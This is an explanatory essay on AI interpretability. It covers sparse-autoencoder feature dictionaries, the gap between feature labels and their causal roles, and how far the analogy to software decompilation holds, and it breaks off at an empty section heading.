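# Knowing a dictionary versus understanding a program: analogies for progress in AI interpretability

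## What a feature dictionary contains and what it leaves out

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Its best-known product for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is the feature dictionary. This is a list, sometimes millions of entries long, of patterns in the model's internal numbers, each with a short description such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code". The dictionary lets researchers describe what is present inside the model at a given moment, but it doesn't give them the rules by which the model gets from one moment to the next. Researchers disagree about how hard those rules will be to find, and they make much of their case through analogies. Some people compare the situation to that of an engineer who has a program's variable names but not its source code. Others compare it to that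 of neuroscientists, who have long catalogued what individual brain cells respond to, or of a student who knows a language's words but not its grammar.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions, and they then stay the same for every text. The model computes new activations for each text. A weight determines how strongly one activation affects a later one.

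In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. They compute a "query" and a "key" at each position, and the better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more of the earlier position's content the layer copies forward. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, and each contains thousands of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the result, back into the residual stream. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the vector into a score for each possible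 next token.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote in 2023 that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but don't understand why its mathematical operations result in the behaviour they see.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Single neurons were the obvious place to look for meaning, but many of them respond to unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

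The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that stands for something a person can describe. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. It represents red, green and blue as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and measures how much of each colour is present by projecting onto its arrow. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −½ for each of the others, and replacing negative readings with zero gives the right answer. If red and green are both present, they add up to a single arrow halfway between them, and each reads only ½. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero. So the scheme works as long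 as the colours rarely occur together. The overlap would also explain why individual neurons look incoherent, since the activation of a neuron that lies along the red arrow still shifts whenever green or blue appears.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions that interfere with one another only slightly. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small artificial networks pack features in this way, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The hypothesis is still disputed. Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that it was the wrong explanation for the image-model neurons that first led much of the field to accept it.

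### How a sparse autoencoder makes the dictionary

If the superposition hypothesis is right, the task is to recover a long list of features from a shorter list of activations. This is generally impossible, for the same reason that two equations can't determine three unknowns, but it becomes feasible if nearly all the features are zero on any given token. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, relies on this sparsity.

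Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and save the activation vector x from one chosen layer at each token. The SAE's encoder then turns x into a sparse code f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W has one row for each feature in the dictionary, so it usually has many more rows than x has entries. Each row produces a weighted sum of the entries of x, b shifts it, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The result is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero after training, and each number is the strength of one feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

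x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, d₂ that of feature 2, and so on, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions to make the following loss small, on average over the saved activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, scaled by λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction of x. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could copy x entry by entry and leave the rest of its features unused, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some newer SAEs enforce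 sparsity more directly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses one type that zeroes any feature below a learned threshold and another that keeps only the k strongest features.

Any analysis that works through the features misses whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, which is the difference between x and x̂. The loss also doesn't measure what the model's later layers do with x, so a direction can enter the dictionary because it recurs in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it lets researchers use a feature's effects as an independent check.

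The SAE produces numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, another language model normally does this. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write each description and then predict, from the description alone, how active the feature would be on text Claude had not yet seen. Some methods also show the labelling model which tokens the feature makes more likely. The labels can be inaccurate. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature whose automatic label looked partly wrong on inspection, because the feature seemed to be active on verbs that take a body part as an argument.

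### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, applied the method to a toy transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One author scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant the scorer could not even form a guess. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the predictive benefit of its MLP layer, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

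Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) did the same for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were active on pictures as well as text, and across languages.

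The team acknowledged that the dictionaries were also incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that were. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features for one layer of one model. They also said that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training the model had.

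Open dictionaries now exist for many models. Google DeepMind (2025) released a set for its whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. But the laboratories that developed the method furthest have moved some of their effort elsewhere. Google DeepMind notes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that its team has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted substantially from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely towards work expected to help safety sooner. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates a whole activation vector into sentences instead of a list of features.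 The sentences are more readable, but they still describe a state.

When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, it compared features to words. English words are combinations of letters, and sentences are combinations of words; similarly, features are combinations of neurons, and the model's internal states are combinations of features. The analogy describes well how a state is composed, but it has no counterpart for the weights, which turn one state into the next. Anthropic acknowledged this limit: "Understanding the representations the model uses doesn't tell us how it uses them". It added that researchers still had to find the circuits involving these features, meaning sets of features or neurons together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

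### Label, role, trace and program

"Understanding a feature" can mean several things, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about the remaining work. One prompt from Templeton and colleagues can illustrate the differences: "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, and Claude 3 Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento". The features active as it does this include one that the researchers labelled "California".

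The label summarises what activates the feature. In this case the top texts are about the state and its earthquakes, wildfires, schools and technology industry. Someone who knows the label can guess fairly well which other texts will activate it.

The feature's role is what it causes later in the network. To measure it, researchers set the feature to zero, leave everything else alone and see what changes, a procedure called ablation. On the Bryant prompt, the California feature was one of the five whose ablation most weakened "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which the model answers with "Boston", ablating the California feature had little effect. That behaviour is sensible, but it can't be inferred from the label "California". The same label would fit a feature that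 makes the model write about California, one that supplies a state to a later step that retrieves capitals, or one that does nothing. Templeton and colleagues noted that a feature could respond to something consistently and still "have no function".

In the one-layer model, features' labels mostly matched their roles. One feature was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and removing the feature damaged the model's predictions of Arabic text. Such a match is easier to get in a model with a single MLP layer, because a feature there can act only on the output. Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet also have roles that match their labels. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

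Labels have done less well in systematic tests. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it pushed the model's output towards the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Across several models, descriptions based on activating texts predicted what would activate a feature better than output-based descriptions did, but they generally captured its effect on the model's output less well. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence worked best.

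Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an even simpler case, a feature that is active on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it makes the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just come before, rather than "primary" itself. They gave 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models an input score for how well each feature matched the tokens that activate it and an output score for how well it promoted the tokens associated with it. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network tended to do well only on the input score, those in the last third only on the output score, and those in the middle did poorly on both. A middle-layer feature that scores poorly may still affect the model's words indirectly, through other features.

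In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that a feature can affect attention without corresponding to any particular word. It can alter the query or the key at its position, and so change which parts of the text the next layer connects. By their criteria, which depend on thresholds they chose, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models pushed the output towards a coherent cluster of words.

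Even testing a feature's effect can mislead if researchers use only one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified a feature in a small Qwen model. The texts that activated the feature most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without amplification, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At the strongest amplification, none did. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A second model, Gemma 2, showed a similar and cleaner switch.

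A trace is an account of how the network computed its output on one input. Templeton and colleagues produced part of a trace for the Bryant prompt by identifying the five features with the largest effects, which stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Labels and activity levels alone would not have produced that list. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt and the California feature the 97th, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". It also comes from a single layer, so it doesn't show how the features are connected, such as whether the Lakers feature helped to activate the California feature or both followed directly from Bryant's name. Later researchers have drawn such connections for individual prompts in diagrams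 called attribution graphs.

The program is the set of general rules by which the network turns earlier features into later ones on any input. For the Bryant question, it would include what activates the California feature in any text, how that feature and the one for capitals together raise the probability of "Sacramento", and whether the same weights also produce the answer for a hockey player in Ontario. Someone who knew the program could predict the model's mistakes, and its answer for an athlete who played in two states, without running it. A trace is not enough to make these predictions, because the network may compute its answer differently on the next prompt. A large collection of traces is good evidence about the rules, but someone still has to infer the rules from them.

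The weights determine everything the model does, so in one sense researchers already have the program. But the weights are billions of numbers rather than rules about California and capitals, and a complete dictionary would not by itself turn them into rules. Templeton and colleagues expected attention layers to have superposition of their own, with features spread across many attention heads (the separate units that make up each layer). They were also increasingly worried about "interference weights", which link unrelated features because their directions overlap. A researcher reading the connections has to distinguish these accidental links from the ones that serve a function.

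### Three questions to put to an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as follows. One thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further property, so the other plausibly has that property too. Its example is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The conclusion is never certain, and its support depends on the differences as well as the similarities, and on whether the similarities are relevant to the further property.

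This suggests three questions to ask about an analogy for interpretability. The first is what corresponds to what. A feature might correspond to a variable, a brain cell or a word, but the analogy also needs a counterpart for the weights, or it won't tell us anything about the program. The second is what the analogy implies about the remaining work. It might imply that naming the parts was the hard step and the rest is routine, or that naming them was the easy step. The third is which difference could undermine that inference. Most differences are harmless. Mars has two moons and the Earth has one, but this hardly matters to Reid's argument. The thinness of the Martian air matters a great deal, because air is part of what makes the Earth habitable. Similarly, a difference between a neural network and a piece of software, a brain or a language counts against the analogy when it removes whatever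 made the work easy or hard in the original case.

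## Decompiling software when the variable names are known

Programmers write software in a language such as C, where variables have names and a reader can see what each line does. A compiler then turns this source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run without the source code. Security analysts often have only the binary. To find out what a piece of malware does, or to repair an old program whose source code is lost, they have to work backwards from the instructions. They call this reverse engineering, and decompiling is the part of it that turns the instructions back into something like source code.

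Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that people who study neural networks face almost the same task as people who decompile software.

### Olah's argument

Olah starts from the fact that a network can receive too many different inputs for anyone to learn what it does by going through them. Software has the same problem, which reverse engineers get around by studying a program's code. The code specifies what the program does on every input and is far shorter than a list of inputs and outputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input, so Olah treats them as a binary and the network's architecture as the unusual machine that runs it. There may be hundreds of billions of weights, but a compiled operating system is also very large, and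 people often manage to understand one eventually.

A running program keeps its intermediate results in memory, and its instructions change what is there. In a network, the activations correspond to memory and the weights to the instructions.

Olah points out that a line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Reverse engineers generally don't have the variable names, so they have to work out what each variable stands for. They may even have to work out where one variable stops and the next starts, which isn't always obvious because memory is one long row of bytes. Olah thinks interpretability researchers likewise have to divide activations into pieces that a person can understand separately, and find out what each piece represents.

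Once researchers know what a network's neurons respond to, they can read each weight as a connection between two features. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah gave an example from an image model. One neuron responds to cars, and the neurons that feed it respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Knowing this, researchers can read the weights leading into the car neuron, which are otherwise just grids of numbers, as a rule that windows at the top and wheels at the bottom are evidence of a car. Olah called the weights the code, and the pictures that researchers use to show what a neuron responds to "just variable names".

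The table lists the essay's correspondences, except for the last row, which comes from the talk. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to explain a network's computation step by step.

| Software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
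| Memory (the program's state) | Activations of a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |
| Source code | Nothing |

Olah concludes that finding and understanding the variables is arguably "the central task", and ranks it above finding a network's modules. Olah writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables "seems terrifying".

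The argument gives good reason to think that researchers need the variables before they can read the weights. It doesn't show that reading the weights is easy afterwards, and Olah never claimed that it was. In the essay, Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and the talk suggests that any interesting real network is probably harder than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Olah was more worried about superposition, which hides the features, and more optimistic about extending small explanations to whole large models, because AI might automate the work and because networks might have modules and recurring patterns that would shorten it. In February 2023 nobody had a feature dictionary for a large language model. Researchers now have them, but they still have to extend small explanations to whole models, the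 part Olah was more optimistic about.

The two parts may overlap. Olah notes in the essay that the meaning of x and y ultimately "comes from how they're used by operations somewhere in the program". If so, researchers can't finish naming the variables before they start on the operations, and a feature's label remains a first guess until they know its role.

Reading single weights as connections between features is also possible only where each feature has a neuron to itself, which the features in a language model's dictionary generally don't. Let d be the direction of an earlier feature, M the grid of weights between two sets of activations, and r the row of numbers that reads off a later feature. If nothing but M lies between the two features, the strength of their connection is

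r · (M d) = the sum of rᵢ Mᵢⱼ dⱼ over all i and j

Nearly every weight in M contributes to this sum, and the same weights contribute to the connections between all the other pairs of features. There are a trillion such pairs between two dictionaries of a million features each. If there is an MLP layer between the two features, the effect of one on the other also depends on what else is active.

### Three programs with the same variables

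Suppose an engineer is studying a bank's payment program and knows the names of its four variables: balance, amount, limit and approved. The line that decides whether a payment goes through could still be any of these:

```
A:  approved = (amount <= balance) and (amount <= limit)
B:  approved = (amount <= balance + limit)
C:  approved = (balance - amount >= limit)
```

In A, the limit is the largest single payment the customer may make. In B it is the allowed overdraft, and in C it is the minimum balance. The name fits all three, but with a balance of 100 and a limit of 30, A approves payments of up to 30, B up to 130 and C up to 70. Similarly, small networks trained on modular addition can have the same features but use different algorithms.

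Besides knowing the features' names, researchers with a feature dictionary can read and change each feature's activity, which is like watching and altering the four variables while the program runs. In the bank's case, a payment of 20 doesn't distinguish the three programs, because they all approve it. A refuses a payment of 50, while B and C approve it. If the engineer then raises the limit from 30 to 60 and tries the same payment again, A switches to approving it, C switches to refusing it, and B still approves it. The engineer can tell which program the bank is using by comparing the two results.

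That was possible because there were only four variables and the engineer already had three candidate rules. A language model has millions of features, and researchers don't start with a list of candidate rules. Tests can also miss exceptions. A fourth program might follow rule A but also approve any payment of exactly 777. Testing it with ordinary payments would probably never reveal this, but anyone who read the code would see it at once.

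### What a decompiler recovers

Compiling removes meaningful variable names, custom data structures and the usual ways of writing loops and branches, according to *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools for recovering source code. Compilers can also rearrange code to make it faster, for example by writing out the body of a loop several times, folding one function into another or deleting code that has no effect. Different source programs can end up as the same binary, so no decompiler is guaranteed to recover the original. The practical aim is readable code that behaves in the same way.

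A conventional decompiler such as Ghidra or Hex-Rays first splits the file into individual instructions, such as "add these two numbers" or "jump to another line if the result is zero", and translates them into a simpler internal language. It then maps the control flow, which is the order in which instructions can run, including where the program branches or repeats. It also follows each value from the instruction that sets it to the instructions that use it. It uses this information to group memory into variables, infer their types (such as a whole number or the address of some text) and rewrite the jumps as loops and if-statements. It usually can't recover the variables' names, so it prints placeholders instead. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) give the example uVar1 in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*.

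So a decompiler recovers what a program does without knowing what its variables stand for. Researchers with a feature dictionary are in nearly the opposite position, with a great many names and few of the operations. For program A, a decompiler might print something like this:

```
uVar4 = (uVar2 <= uVar1) && (uVar2 <= uVar3)
```

Anyone who can read C could work out which payments go through from this line, but not from the four names. Kohli and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested AI recovery methods on 45,000 samples. Removing the symbols, the names that some binaries still contain, mainly made the recovered code less readable.

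It matters much more that the variables themselves are right. Liu and colleagues describe a function that converts a position number into a column and row of a grid. It works through the grid in bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. The original code has one variable for the standard width, which is always 6, and another for the width of the current band. The AI system SK2Decompile merged them into one. Its version passed all ten tests that came with the function, because none of them reached the last band, where the two widths differ. But for position 100 in a grid of 16 columns and 8 rows, the original gives column 12 and row 6, while the AI's version gives column 8 and row −2, which doesn't exist. On 100 new inputs, the AI's version agreed with the original 70 times, while the raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays agreed every time.

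This example supports Olah's emphasis on variables. A wrong name doesn't change what a program does, but a wrong division into variables can, and the error may show up only in rare cases. A feature dictionary contains both a division (the set of features) and names (the labels). Studies of variable names in software are therefore relevant to the labels, but they don't show whether the features are the variables the network uses.

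Liu and colleagues also measured how often AI rewriting goes wrong, using 300 library functions from GitHub. The strongest AI system they tested for tidying up Ghidra's output raised the share of functions that would compile from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that behaved like the original on every test input from 74% to 62%. Ghidra leaves placeholders where it fails, so a reader can see the gaps. The AI systems tended to fill these gaps with invented types, fields and function calls that look just like the parts they got right.

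### What names add for the reader

Names help people who already have the code. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find faults in short functions. Each developer saw some code with whole words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. They found faults 19% faster when the names were words, and abbreviations were no better than single letters. An earlier report on the experiment, *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, gives median times of about 1 minute 25 seconds with words and 1 minute 40 seconds with single letters. One of the functions was supposed to collect all the curly brackets in a text, but added them to the wrong list. Good names would help a developer notice this, but the names alone wouldn't have shown it, because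 the fault was in the operation.

The benefit is less clear when a tool has guessed the names. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, recruited 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, most of them students. Each person read four decompiled functions and answered two questions about each. Some of the functions, chosen at random, came with names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool that predicts the originals. DIRTY's suggestions made no significant difference to how many questions people got right or how long they took, though people liked having the names. With so few functions and participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

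The study's most telling result concerns a function with three inputs: a tree of data, a second function to run at each point of the tree, and some extra information. DIRTY suggested reasonable names and types for the last two but swapped them. Nearly half of the people who saw these suggestions mixed up the two inputs, while almost everyone who saw the plain output, with names like a2 and a3, got them right (p = 0.011). Those who saw the swapped names and still answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input. One line ran the input called "e" as a function and passed "cmp" to it, which showed that "e" was the function. They could check the names because they could see the code's operations, but someone who has a feature's label without its connections can't check the label this way.

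Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of help in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They recorded 109 hours of 24 novices and 24 experts reverse-engineering two programs. For one program, chosen at random, participants could ask a language model to summarise functions, suggest names or answer questions. Two researchers scored the participants' written explanations of the programs out of 8. With AI help, novices earned about 98% more points per minute and roughly matched the experts, whose rate hardly changed. Participants used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, and current ones would probably help more.

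The result for names was different. People who added more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number added by the AI had no such relationship with understanding. Bad naming by the AI doesn't explain this, since it correctly named functions that implement well-known algorithms 85% of the time, against 66% for people, and there was no significant difference on other functions. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces analysts to commit to a view of what a function does. People may also name things more readily once they understand them. Either way, much of the value of a name in this study seems to have come from the work that led to it. Language models write most feature labels, so researchers who read those labels are more like the participants who got their names from the AI.

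Olah hoped that AI could take over much of the work of reading networks, but AI models can also rely too much on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed the variables in programs without changing what the programs did. Models generally did worse when the names were placeholders. When the names came from an unrelated program, the models' answers often shifted towards what that program did. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that without meaningful names, models described programs line by line instead of stating their purpose. Models also got worse at predicting code's output, which doesn't depend on the names. The larger models that Shen and colleagues tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are now old, and newer ones may be less easily misled. But an AI that explains a network's connections will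 rely on labels that another AI wrote, and could repeat mistakes in those labels.

### Reverse engineers rarely want the whole program

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse-engineering software and hardware. Nanda had thought the goal of reverse engineering was to turn whole programs back into source code. Yona explained that this is rarely the goal and is extremely hard, and the notes call attempting it "a massive waste of time".

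An engineer usually wants to find one thing in a very large file, such as a security flaw, while translating as few instructions as possible. Beginners tend to follow every movement of data in memory. Experts run the program on many inputs, guess how a programmer would have written the relevant part, and look for evidence to decide between their guesses. Yona's example was finding the code in Photoshop that rejects a wrong serial number. The engineer sets a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every place that opens a pop-up window, and then enters a wrong number. The engineer can then trace back from the breakpoint that triggers to the code that checked the number.

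If interpretability is similar, researchers may not need a language model's whole program to explain how it answers one kind of question. The ablations that picked out the California and Lakers features on the Kobe Bryant prompt were one such shortcut. These shortcuts work best when researchers know which behaviour to look for and can trigger it. In the 2023 talk, Olah described a much more ambitious hope for AI safety, that of being able to say a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. Researchers couldn't establish that by studying only behaviour they had already seen.

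Yona also pointed out a "big disanalogy" (the notes' phrase) between software and neural networks. The representations that matter in software are mostly those of its inputs, and these are standard, whereas finding the representations in a neural network takes a great deal of effort. If a program opens images, for example, an engineer knows that it will store a height and a width and will probably decompress the file. Decompression takes a lot of floating-point multiplication (multiplication of numbers with fractional parts), which is unusual elsewhere in a program. A block of such multiplications near the code that loads images is very likely to be the decompressor.

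A feature dictionary is a bigger achievement than a list of variable names would be in software, because it supplies representations that software engineers mostly have from the start. Even with those representations, engineers find it extremely hard to decompile a whole program, which suggests that the rest of the work in interpretability isn't routine.

### The comparison with Deep Blue

Sceptics use software differently, as a standard that interpretability falls far short of. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare current models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every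 number in the program meant and predicted, with some confidence, how changing it would affect the program's behaviour. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can mostly say only that a number has something to do with a concept, much as a biochemist might suspect that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that impressed them. In 2024, a number of chatbots would say that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which units were most active inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it made this mistake. They had automatically generated descriptions of the texts that usually activated each unit, and these linked some of the most active units to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these units,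 the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but added that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

Deep Blue is a useful standard for knowing a variable. Its engineers knew everything each number stood for, that it stood for nothing else, and what would happen if it changed. Features whose labels don't predict their effects fall far short of that standard. But the engineers knew this because they had written the program. Someone with only the binary would have started out knowing almost none of it, and reverse engineers do make progress from that position. The comparison shows how far interpretability is from the knowledge that software engineers take for granted, but it isn't good evidence of how hard that knowledge is to get. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, but they don't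 derive these figures from anything.

Even someone who knows all the numbers may not be able to predict what a program will do. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have worked out its next move in their heads, because otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov without it.

### Where software is a poor guide

In some ways a network should be easier to reverse-engineer than a binary. It uses only a few kinds of operation, and it applies them in the same order to every token. A program can repeat a loop any number of times or jump to code it has just decrypted. Some programmers also deliberately hide what their software does, while developers don't normally train language models to be hard to read.

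Researchers can also run a network as often as they like, read and change any activation, and give their colleagues an exact copy. Olah's talk lists these as advantages over neuroscience, but software engineers have most of them too. A further advantage over ordinary software is that a network's output mostly changes smoothly as its activations change, so researchers can calculate how a slight change to each one would affect the output, for all the activations at once. This wouldn't work on the payment program, where a slight change to the limit usually makes no difference but at some point flips the decision.

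Other differences make the remaining work harder than the analogy suggests. Yona recommends thinking like the programmer, who had reasons for choosing the variables and often expected other people to read the code, but nobody chose the variables of a language model. Training turns an objective into weights, and as Olah said in the talk, there was never any source code in between. Olah thinks the weights are the code, and that there is no simpler explanation of the car neuron than the way windows and wheels feed into it. This seems right for a single neuron, but for a whole model it might mean that the full explanation is almost as long as the list of weights.

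Decompilers also depend on assumptions about what kind of source code a program came from. Kohli and colleagues found that both conventional and AI tools do much worse on programs that weren't written in C. With a neural network, researchers don't know what the equivalent of source code would look like.

A processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction does, and a single instruction can carry out a whole step of a program's logic, such as checking whether an amount exceeds a limit. The operations in a neural network are just as well documented, but a single multiplication means very little, and a rule as simple as this check might involve thousands of weights that are also used in other rules.

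The analogy's biggest weakness is that variables in software are exact. A limit of 30 is exactly 30 whatever the balance is, and an engineer who has found all four variables knows everything the payment decision depends on. The strength of a feature is only an estimate, because features can overlap, and the dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained. If the engineer's variables had the same limitations, something other than those four might also affect the bank's decisions. Even after the experiment with the limit, the engineer couldn't tell whether rule A was the program's real rule or only happened to match the payments they had tried.

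## Whether the features found are the variables the network uses

The comparison with decompiling assumes that a feature dictionary contains the program's own variables. It could instead contain quantities that rebuild the activations well and are easy to describe, but that no later step of the network uses. A thought experiment by Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, shows how this could happen.

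### A giraffe made of fifty numbers

Bushnaq imagines a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, for qualities such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to choose which shapes to draw. They have no variable for "giraffe", because a giraffe is one setting of the fifty numbers. If researchers trained an SAE on these later layers while people asked for many kinds of animal, Bushnaq guesses that it would produce features such as "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary, he guesses, would add features like "fat giraffe".

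The reason is the SAE's training loss. Suppose that all fifty numbers are 1 for a giraffe and that each has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. A dictionary of qualities would need fifty active features of strength 1, for a total penalty of 50. A dictionary of animals would need only one feature, pointing along the sum of the fifty directions, which has length √50, so the penalty would be about 7. Both dictionaries rebuild the giraffe perfectly, so training favours the animal dictionary for its lower penalty, if it has room for all the animals.

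If researchers set the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn, the drawing layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. So the layers don't work from a stored list of species, although someone who saw only the dictionary of animals might conclude that they do.

Ablation might not expose the mistake. Removing the giraffe feature would remove all fifty numbers at once and ruin the drawing, so the feature would seem to do exactly what its label suggests. To find the real variables, researchers would have to change furriness by itself, which they would probably do only if they already suspected it was a variable.

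An SAE might still find the fifty qualities, however. A language model can do a huge number of tasks, but it does roughly one at a time. It doesn't need an animal's tail length while it completes a Latin sentence, so the qualities would be zero on most text, which is the kind of sparsity an SAE is trained to find. The SAE also has to cover every task with a limited number of features, and it may do better to use fifty features for animals in general than one for each species. On this view, whether an SAE finds the qualities or the species depends on the size of the dictionary relative to the number of tasks, which is hard to estimate for a real model.

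The model might also use both the giraffe feature and height. One part of it could read "giraffe" to retrieve the fact that giraffes live in Africa, while another reads height to draw the neck. An SAE writes each activation vector as a sum of features, and a giraffe feature already includes the giraffe's height, so adding a separate height feature would count the height twice. A dictionary could therefore rebuild the activations perfectly and still omit a variable that the model reads.

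### Transistors and applications

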